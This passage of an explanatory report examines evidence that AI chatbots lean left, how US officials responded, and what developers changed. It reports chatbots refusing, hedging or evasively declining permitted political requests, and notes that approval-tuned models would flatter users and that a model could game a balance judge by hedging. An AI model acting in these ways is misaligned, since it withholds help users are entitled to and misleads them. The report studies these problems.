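| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative version | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal version | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced version | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The scores are averages on a five-step scale where a neutral response counts as 0.50 and "agree" as 0.75, not percentages of people who approved. Conservatives on average mildly approved of GPT's usual answers, and liberals approved more clearly. The gap of 0.12 is about half a step. It is a real lean, but much smaller than a reader might expect from the *Post*'s figure of 80%, which is the share of answers that gave only the left's side.

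Grok's usual answers and GPT's balanced answers each had a gap of 0.01, but both sides liked GPT's balanced answers more. GPT's balanced version came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other version did so on more than three.

Some issues also differed from the average. Most of the models' usual answers on school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, pleased the conservative side more. Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action but conservative on deportation and transgender athletes. The "conservative side" here means people who took the conservative position on a given issue, and many participants took the liberal position on others. Participants also approved less of answers when the question itself was politically or emotionally charged, which suggests that tests with neutral wording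 may overstate how much users approve of chatbots' answers.

Grok's political lean is the hardest to determine. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI of chatbots' answers to election and news questions. Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 role-played dilemmas, such as how to respond when their city becomes a sanctuary for immigrants. Seven leaned left. Grok's average was slightly right of centre, but its answers varied so much that the difference from centre was not statistically significant. The two studies used different versions of Grok, and Grok may also be less consistent than its rivals.

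### Marking an answer down for including the other side

People preferred answers that gave only their own side. Conservatives' approval fell from 0.74 for the conservative version to 0.68 for the balanced one, and liberals' approval fell from 0.75 for the liberal version to 0.69. The drop was much larger on a few issues. When the answer also included the other side's case, approval fell by 26% among opponents of legal abortion and by 14% among supporters of shifting police funding to social services.

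Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to participants disapproving of including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph. Some participants said so directly, including an opponent of school vouchers who complained about a balanced answer that "there are not two sides of this coin". The explanation is probably right for many participants, but equal space doesn't guarantee equally good arguments. For example, GPT may have written a weaker paragraph against abortion than for it.

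In the same survey, agreement that "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% on average between the one-sided and balanced versions. Many people who liked an answer less because it included their opponents' views still accepted that it was fair. A company that tuned its chatbot to maximize each user's approval would therefore tend to tell people what they want to hear. It would have less reason to do so if it asked users about fairness.

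### The hostile media effect

In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment in which Stanford students watched the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, while pro-Arab students thought they were biased in Israel's favour. People with strong views on an issue tend to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against them. Researchers call this the hostile media effect and have since found it many times.

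Vallone and his colleagues had two explanations. A partisan who believes the facts are mostly on his side will find it unfair when a broadcaster treats both sides as equally credible. The two groups also seemed to perceive different content in the same coverage.

This helps explain why the MRC sees Gemini as hostile to conservatives while a left-leaning blogger sees it as protecting Trump. It may also explain why Republicans in the Stanford and Dartmouth study saw more slant than Democrats did in identical answers. A conservative's sincere belief that an answer is biased is therefore weak evidence on its own, and so is a liberal's belief that it is fair.

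The effect can't explain why both parties saw a slant in the same direction. Democrats saw a slant to the left in the models of seven of the eight companies, but they should have seen one to the right if partisanship alone explained the ratings. Dislike of a particular company also couldn't have affected the ratings much, because participants didn't know which model they were judging.

In the later study, conservatives gave the balanced answers an approval score of 0.68, almost the same as liberals did, but gave GPT's usual answers only 0.60. Something in the usual answers put them off. A general distrust of AI doesn't explain the difference either, because it should have lowered conservatives' approval of every answer, including the balanced ones.

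Evidence that doesn't depend on readers' feelings supports the same conclusion. The *Post*'s reporter counted which arguments appeared. Khetan and Khetan used model judges, which have their own biases. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the judges gave a deliberately balanced response an average of 15.5. Treating that score as the true centre would lower the seven left-leaning models' averages from between 25 and 39 to between 9 and 23. The models would still lean left, though this correction is rough because it relies on one control response.

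The finding that chatbot answers lean left is well supported for most products, but the size of the lean is less certain. Republicans and Democrats estimate it differently, and there is no neutral observer to say which group is right.

### Trust by party

Surveys in 2026 mostly found small differences in how much Republicans and Democrats trust chatbots, and some found that Republicans trust them more. Republicans would probably trust chatbots less than Democrats do if as many of them believed chatbots are biased as believe social media platforms censor political views.

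- In March, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026). With 1,000 people in the whole sample, a gap that small could be chance.
- In May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios (2026) suggests that Trump's support for the technology may be reassuring some members of his party.
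- In June, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics, as The Center Square's *Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026) reported. Among Republicans 39% did trust it, compared with 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents.

Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy research group, in which about half of voters thought AI tools were biased. Of that half, 40% thought the bias was liberal, which is about one in five of all voters polled. The published figures don't separate voters by party, so the share among Republicans could be much higher.

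These surveys can't confirm or refute the complaint, because people may distrust a chatbot for inventing facts, or trust it because they have never noticed what it leaves out. In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of voters who used AI for political information trusted what they got. This gives some support to the MRC's worry that users don't recognize slant, although participants in the two blind studies readily noticed the lean when researchers asked them to judge the answers.

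### Expert consensus and questions of value

A left-leaning answer isn't always a flaw. The Decoder objects that on some of the *Post*'s topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding a conservative answer would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. If a user asks whether humans are warming the climate, an accurate answer will please more liberals than conservatives, and the chatbot shouldn't change it for that reason.

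The objection is much weaker for questions about what a government should do. Research can estimate whether executions deter murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. A majority can be wrong, but no experts have the authority to settle the matter. Appealing to human rights doesn't settle it either, because people also disagree about whether execution violates them.

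Stray and colleagues designed their study with this distinction in mind. They asked about carbon taxes, for example, rather than whether climate change is happening. The lean appeared anyway, so expert consensus can't be the whole explanation.

Disagreement about facts may still explain part of the lean. Someone's view of a carbon tax depends partly on how much warming they expect, and people also disagree about which sources to trust. A chatbot that gives the standard scientific estimates before discussing the tax may seem biased to a reader who rejects them. To find out how much of the lean comes from this, researchers could have specialists check the factual claims in each answer, then ask readers from both sides to judge only the choice and framing of the arguments.

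Approval is a limited standard because people can approve of a falsehood. Stray and colleagues expect opponents to punish misleading arguments, which would push chatbots towards accuracy, but acknowledge this is untested. They also reject the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because such a chatbot would have to withhold the facts most likely to change minds.

Hall likewise wants chatbots to present the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. He cites a case from February 2024 in which Gemini failed to do this. A user asked who had harmed society more, Hitler or Elon Musk with his memes, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

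## What have US officials done about the complaint?

Republican officials have demanded documents from AI companies, proposed to treat hidden ideological steering as consumer deception, and made political neutrality a condition of selling AI to the federal government. The purchasing rules have gone furthest, but drafters removed most of the language about ideology from the main contract clause before it became mandatory in October 2026.

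### Two investigations

Platformer reported that Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 to look for evidence that the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. Such pressure is called jawboning, and internal records are the right place to look for it. An email in which an official asked a company to make its chatbot avoid a subject would reveal a motive, which tests of what a chatbot refuses to answer cannot do. No such email seems to have become public.

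That July, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' low ranking of Trump when asked to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey called this "a straightforward historical question". He threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices, saying they had promised the public unbiased facts.

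He demanded "all documents" about suppressing or obscuring any input "in order to produce a deliberately curated response". Platformer pointed out that this could cover almost everything a company has written about training its model, since training is largely teaching a model to prefer some responses over others.

The question was also less straightforward than Bailey suggested. Historians can establish what each president said and did about antisemitism, but ranking five of them means deciding how much each act counts. The easiest way for a company to address Bailey's complaint about slant would have been to add a new guardrail that stopped its chatbot from ranking presidents at all.

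Two First Amendment scholars told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said Missouri may enforce its consumer protection laws but may not use the threat of enforcement to change how a company's product ranks Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford thought the letters could work anyway. Companies often find it easier to appease an official than to fight one, and the documents they hand over may contain embarrassing remarks about conservatives. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft did not comment to Platformer. Bailey had not written to xAI, even though its chatbot, Grok, had just been calling itself "MechaHitler".

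Bailey left office that September for a senior post at the FBI, and Missouri doesn't appear to have sued any of the four companies.

### The order against "woke AI"

The federal purchasing rules began with the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on July 23, 2025. He said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

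The order gives three examples as justification and names no companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches the images Gemini produced in February 2024. Another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Only the second example is a refusal, and it concerns race rather than political party.

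Agencies may buy only large language models developed in line with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output.

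The ban on built-in judgments exempts those "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore make the best case for racial quotas if an employee asks for it. The exemption also covers judgments that users can readily find out about. Under the order, the White House budget office must let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

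### What a vendor must document

The order gave the budget office 120 days to turn it into instructions. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued them 21 days late, on December 11, 2025, as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo is drier than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that it reads like guidance for high-risk contracts and uses the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. The memo also leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle.

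Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
2. a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
3. tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
4. a way for users to report output that violates the two principles, for which an ordinary inbox will do

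Large developers already publish most of this. A vendor could supply all four without ever having measured political bias.

An agency can also ask for information that relates much more closely to the complaint, including the system prompt, the types of output that safety filters restrict, any changes that a reseller has made to the model, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". If agencies asked for the refusal rates on each side of those pairs, they would have the figures that the largest public tests have mostly left out. But M-26-04 sets no passing score and doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

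Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticized the memo as too soft, arguing that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny. The memo's text supports both points. The bias tests it mentions are "conducted by the vendor", and agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, although they should do so before extending a contract.

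A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. The budget office's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

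### How the contract clause shrank

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the government buys its software. It published a draft clause on AI in March 2026, a revised draft in June and a final version at the end of September. Most of the text deals with who owns government data and who may see it, but each version also has terms on bias:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
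|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on building in ideological judgments | Yes | Yes, with a list of methods | No |
| Government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government may suspend the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
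| Cap on the contractor's costs if it is dismissed for cause | None | A percentage set for each contract | 25% of the order |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closest to a federal ban on refusals. It would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of their makers' "discretionary policies", whether the request was for a political speech or for help with surveillance or weapons. Contractors would have had to lift restrictions in filters or system prompts, but the draft did not require companies to retrain their models. Contractors could apparently have left in place the refusals that models learned in training, which seem to be the most common kind.

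Lawyers disagreed about whether this ban was still in the proposal in June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reported that it had been removed. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, listed it among the unchanged terms. Both firms agreed that the neutrality terms had become more specific. Contractors could not introduce partisan judgments through their choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or the documents a model consults. Jenner & Block also noted that the new draft no longer mentioned DEI and had dropped the phrase "commercial efforts", so contractors would have to guarantee the result.

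It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that a model is even-handed when its score depends partly on which judge grades it. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft of GSA's AI clause, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were among their main concerns. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the entire draft.

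GSA received more than 75 comments and then cut the neutrality principle. The final clause calls for contractors to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model that prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and indicates uncertainty. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Her account of the final terms mentions no ban on refusals.

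Some political terms remain. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output, and the government may run its own tests. If GSA cancels a $1 million order for cause, the new cap limits the company's share of the cost of removing its product to $250,000.

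The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. It covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products that the government buys, but not AI that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that can take effect before a formal rulemaking. That rulemaking will include another round of comments, so the wording could change again.

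Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when she saw that most of the principles were gone. She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the cuts showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But she also said that GSA was limited in what it could change, because Trump's order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles.

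On October 20, the day after GSA's clause took effect, John Tenaglia, a senior Pentagon procurement official, made the same point in a memo reminding the armed services that compliance with the order was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's three attachments: a form for choosing which documents to require from a vendor, standard wording for inviting bids, and standard wording for the contract itself. Tenaglia wrote that they would help staff "document, solicit, and enforce" the unbiased AI principles. Each branch can adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase. A Pentagon contract may therefore include more about ideology than a GSA contract, which may contain little.

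### The government as a customer

The order justifies itself as the government choosing its own tools. It says the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...", but that agencies have a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to ideology.

This argument is persuasive for many purchases. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain veterans' benefits has no reason to pay for unrequested opinions on race or gender, whether from the left or the right. It could tell a human employee to keep such opinions out of official letters. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the sale and keep selling its chatbot to everyone else.

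The defence is weaker if the terms change what everyone else gets. Developers usually train one model and sell it to many customers, so a federal rule about training could affect private users as much as government staff. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), holding that the government may decide what a programme it funds will say, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

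The purchasing rules can be read to stay on the right side of that line. A vendor can add instructions to the government's copy of a model and leave the public version alone, and M-26-04 lists customizable system instructions among the controls an agency may ask about. The June draft came closer to the line because it regulated how training data was selected. The final clause still mentions training, but only in connection with factual accuracy and objectivity, which most customers want anyway. Even so, a company might decide that maintaining two versions is too much trouble, or that a more cautious public chatbot would please the officials who approve its contracts.

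### What counts as "ideological content"?

Critics of the clause focus on the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to label certain content "ideological" and refuse to work with a company that produces it.

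The text gives her good grounds. "Unsolicited" is fairly clear, since it excludes a speech the user asked for, but "ideological" is not. Suppose an employee asks for a short history of the Voting Rights Act, and the model's answer refers to systemic racism. Trump's order lists systemic racism as part of DEI, the only ideology it names as a dogma, but many historians would say the law can't be explained without describing something like it. The quoted terms of the clause don't establish who is right, and the government may also test for "other factors determined by the Government". Under the June draft, it could keep its test questions secret unless it used the results against a contractor.

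The order's exception for prompted or visible judgments answers some of this criticism. A chatbot can still write partisan material on request, so the order gives companies no reason to refuse to write a speech for a conservative or a liberal. Read literally, the exception would also let a vendor give its model a political outlook as long as users could easily find out about it, which makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule.

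But the exception applies only to the ban on built-in judgments. The sentence before that ban requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", with no exception for a vendor that discloses its model's politics. GSA's March draft copied the ban but left out the exception. The word "unsolicited" in the final clause roughly preserves the exception for judgments the user prompts, but the clause has no obvious equivalent of the exception for judgments accessible to the user. A contractor could therefore comply with the order and still fail the government's test if it published a system prompt that favours some view and that view then appeared in an answer. The judgment would be accessible to the user but still unsolicited.

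The order also bans only judgments that a developer builds in intentionally. An unintended slant or gap in refusals would probably not violate the ban. The left-leaning answers of Gab's Arya, for example, seem to be unintended. The order may therefore disappoint conservatives who expect it to remove the lean that readers of both parties have noticed.

### Is this the pressure conservatives objected to?

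In *Murthy v. Missouri*, conservatives accused Biden's officials of informally pressuring social media companies. Critics now say that Republicans are doing the same to AI companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even the final clause leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". He thought it offered less opportunity for "political weaponization" than the earlier drafts, however.

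The charge fits some of these actions better than others. GSA published its drafts, invited comments twice and gave way on the terms that companies disliked most, which is very different from privately calling an executive about a post. Anyone can read and dispute the result. But the government can now suspend a model whenever it likes. An official who wants a different answer about the president could make a contractor nervous without proving bias, and the contractor might change its product without telling anyone why.

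Bailey's letters are much closer to what conservatives complained about. He threatened companies with legal action, rather than setting terms as a customer, because of what their products had said about one politician from his own party. He called the rankings "this new wave of censorship targeted at our President", which stretches "censorship" to cover a private company's unflattering opinion of an official. If Biden's officials were wrong to press Facebook over vaccine posts while holding regulatory power over it, it is hard to explain why Bailey was right.

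In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement that also reaches beyond the government's own purchases (FTC, 2026). Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI's output to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. The commission reasons that companies lead people to expect the most accurate answer the system can give. Ordinary errors would not count as deception, because nobody designs a model to make them.

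A company could protect itself by disclosing its aims, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC proposes policy statement on AI accuracy and ideological manipulation* (2026) notes that a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what a reasonable user expects. This standard is stricter than the one in Trump's purchasing order, which accepts technical documents. OpenAI, for example, publishes long rules for its models' behaviour, but most of its users have probably never seen them.

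The proposal also targets state laws and singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The commission says the act may push companies to suppress accurate output to avoid liability for disparate impact. In the commission's view, federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law forces a company to deceive its customers.

The principle that companies should not secretly steer their customers is sound. But to show that a company has distorted an answer, the commission must first say what the undistorted answer would have been. That is easy for a picture of an eighteenth-century pope but much harder for a question about the death penalty, and the commissioners who would decide are political appointees. The theory would fit hidden restrictions better, but it has little to do with refusals, because a user who reads "I can't help with that" knows that the chatbot is withholding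 something.

### The "woke" label and the Anthropic dispute

In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic "woke" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about Claude's politics. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

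Those bans restrict what a customer may do with Claude, and they would apply regardless of the customer's party. They don't affect whether Claude will write a speech against gun control or how it answers a question about abortion. Someone can think Anthropic was wrong to limit the military and still find no evidence in the dispute that its chatbot treats conservatives unfairly. Likewise, Claude Haiku would still have a higher refusal rate for conservative users if Anthropic had given the Pentagon everything it wanted.

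The Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court in Washington later backed the decision. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the court relied on a broad reading of a law on federal supply chain security, and the ruling is likely to make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

McSherry fears that officials applying GSA's clause will call content "ideological" when they simply dislike it. Trump used a similar word for a company's policy on weapons and surveillance, which makes that fear easier to understand.

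## What have developers changed, and did it work?

Developers have rewritten the rules their chatbots follow, trained them to give partial answers instead of refusing, and added standing instructions about political balance. Most leading chatbots now refuse few political requests. Developers have had less success getting chatbots to help both sides equally well, and the largest measured improvement comes from a research experiment, not a product.

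### OpenAI's rules on political topics

In January 2025 OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American AI industry. A spokesperson said the company was streamlining the document, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). OpenAI said objectivity was still a key goal.

The next month OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec that told its models, under the heading "Seek the truth together", to default to objectivity but be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* noted that, under this version, refusing to discuss a topic can itself be a form of agenda. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, ChatGPT should, for example, help someone start a tobacco company without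 raising ethical questions, but it still shouldn't help anyone forge a doctor's signature.

Some of these rules are easier to override than others. A model may set aside a "guideline" when the context suggests that the user would want it to, but it may set aside a stronger default only in response to an explicit request. OpenAI (2025) uses political debate to explain why it writes defaults, arguing that a model would be less predictable if it had to work out in every conversation how to stay neutral while helping people explore ideas.

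Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults in the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a conservative view of tariffs and get one, but the model should not offer it just because it thinks the user would like it. A model that followed this rule would give liberals and conservatives the same answer to the same open question, which many of the models in persona tests did not do. The update also tells models to use past conversations and memories to understand what people want, so they have to learn a user's preferences without guessing which political answer would please that user.

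Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in practice to the old one. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### OpenAI's test of its own models

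OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded".

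A model judge, OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking, checked the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- declining a political question without a valid reason

The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Unjustified refusals were rare. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and the charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than the charged conservative ones. This partly supports the critics, because it suggests the models went along with an angry liberal more readily than with an angry conservative.

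OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all real ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, showed any sign of political bias. If one response in a thousand concerned a disputed political question, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI didn't publish what share of responses were political, so someone who asks about politics can't use the estimate to work out how likely a biased answer is.

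Brookings objected that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test and little detail about how it wrote the questions. OpenAI also based the scoring on its own Model Spec, so the test measures how well its models meet the company's idea of objectivity. The *Washington Post* later found that GPT-5.5 usually gave only the left's position, which is one of the five faults. The two results can both be right, because the *Post* tested a newer model and allowed only 30 words, but one-sided coverage is clearly still a problem.

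### Partial answers instead of refusals

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from flat refusals to "safe completions", answers that leave out only the risky part. Partial answers are more useful than refusals, but they can make unequal treatment harder to detect. For example, a researcher who counted only refusals could miss the difference between GPT-5.5's answers about Islam and Christianity.

It is unclear whether safe completions made OpenAI's models more helpful with political requests. Phan and colleagues also ran their test of paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, on older models. GPT-4o scored 52% for helpfulness, and o3 and GPT-5 both scored 87%. OpenAI made o3 before it adopted safe completions, so something else must explain that rise. GPT-5.2 then lost the whole gain, scoring 51%, and GPT-5.5 recovered to 76%. Phan and colleagues don't explain the drop.

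Anthropic's models improved more over the longer term. Claude 3 Opus scored only 24% in the same test, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64%.

### Anthropic's instructions on balance

Anthropic gives Claude detailed political instructions in the system prompt for its consumer website. When a user asks it to argue for a position, Claude should give the best case the position's defenders would make, even if it strongly disagrees, and present the case as theirs. It may decline because of possible harm only if the position is extreme, such as support for targeted political violence. It should end with opposing views or disputes about the evidence, and it may decline to share its own opinions on current political debates. Anthropic also tells Claude to be wary of humour based on stereotypes, "including stereotypes of majority groups". That instruction would apply to the old complaint that ChatGPT told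 jokes about men but not about women.

When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 these instructions, its tone became more balanced but its answers became less helpful. The two scores changed by about 12 percentage points each, so their average barely moved. Many responses that the judge had rated fully helpful became only partially helpful.

Some of this loss may come from how the researchers defined helpfulness. Their judge accepts a brief caveat but marks a response down for discussing opposing views at length, and Anthropic tells Claude to end with opposing views. Some users, such as students, may want that extra paragraph, but a speechwriter will probably delete it. Claude is supposed to add it to every argument, "even for positions you agree with", so Anthropic at least intends the hedging to be equal.

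Adding instructions to a system prompt is an easy remedy, but a business that builds its own product on Claude won't get those instructions unless it includes them.

### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues also tried to train a model to be both helpful and balanced. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and called the method Political Consistency Training. It works as follows:

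1. A language model goes through Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and picks out about 500 topics that divide the left and the right.
2. A model writes requests such as "Tell me how good X is" and "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, movement or person from one side. The researchers use 500 of these, drawn from both sides.
3. The researchers also write 500 open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two sample answers, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin.
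4. Qwen answers the requests. One judge scores the answers to the "good" and "bad" requests for helpfulness. Another places the answers to the open requests on a five-point scale between the two samples.
5. Training makes Qwen more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well.

Training with only the tone judge would teach a model to hedge everything, because two equally evasive answers are perfectly balanced. Claude 3 Opus had a similar profile, with the most balanced tone and the lowest helpfulness of any Claude model tested. A model trained with only the helpfulness judge would argue whatever the user asked but could still use loaded words or selective evidence that favoured one side.

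Using both judges blocks these shortcuts. On the open requests, the tone judge also checks whether the answer has any substance. The reward is the product of a score for balance (4, 2 or 1) and a score for substance (3, 1 or 0):

| Answer to an open request | Reaches a real conclusion | Reaches only a vague one | Broken or purely descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Somewhat slanted | 6 | 2 | 0 |
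| Strongly slanted | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The best strategy is to be balanced and still reach a conclusion. A somewhat slanted answer with a real conclusion scores 6, compared with 4 for a balanced answer that ends by calling the issue "complex".

After training, Qwen's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to 0%. The gain is convincing partly because the test's requests are quite different from those used in training, and because a different model judged the results (GPT-5.5) than judged the training (Gemini). On the researchers' own test, helpfulness rose from 52% to 95% and balanced tone from 21% to 62%. A stricter judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave the trained model only 45% for tone, which suggests its responses were still often unbalanced.

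The method's idea of balance is also debatable. It rewards answers that fall midway between a left-wing and a right-wing sample written by Gemini. If the right-wing samples were milder than the left-wing ones, Qwen would learn a "centre" that was too far left. Phan and colleagues checked the samples, and they acknowledge both this risk and that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus position. Neither judge looks up whether an answer's claims are true.

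A refusal rate of zero is good only if the model still refuses dangerous requests, and the published tests of the trained model covered only political bias. Each request was also made on its own, so the training might not help a user who reveals his politics over a long conversation.

### Labelling the slant of training data

Developers may not be able to find unbiased training examples, since human raters and model judges can both have political leanings. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn from biased examples without absorbing the bias if the developer labelled each example with its slant.

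The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 3,240 pairs of political prompts, writing each answer as a strong or moderate progressive or a strong or moderate conservative. They then trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the answers, one with the correct political label on each example, one with the labels shuffled, and one with no labels. During testing, they gave the version trained on correct labels a label that had never appeared in training, "UNBIASED". They reasoned that a model that had learned how the labels relate to the writing might be able to produce what an unbiased writer would.

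| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Random labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| No labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Original model, no extra training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct labels helped, and the extra text alone wasn't responsible, because random labels failed. But the original model was more even-handed than any version trained on the biased examples. Training on them without labels lowered its even-handedness by 32.2 points, and correct labels recovered 15 of those points. A developer with an ordinary chatbot would have done better not to train it on these examples at all.

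The method could still be useful to a company that has to rely on politically lopsided raters and knows which way they lean. But the experiment was small, and the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was closely related to the model that wrote the training examples.

### Grok as the alternative to "woke" chatbots

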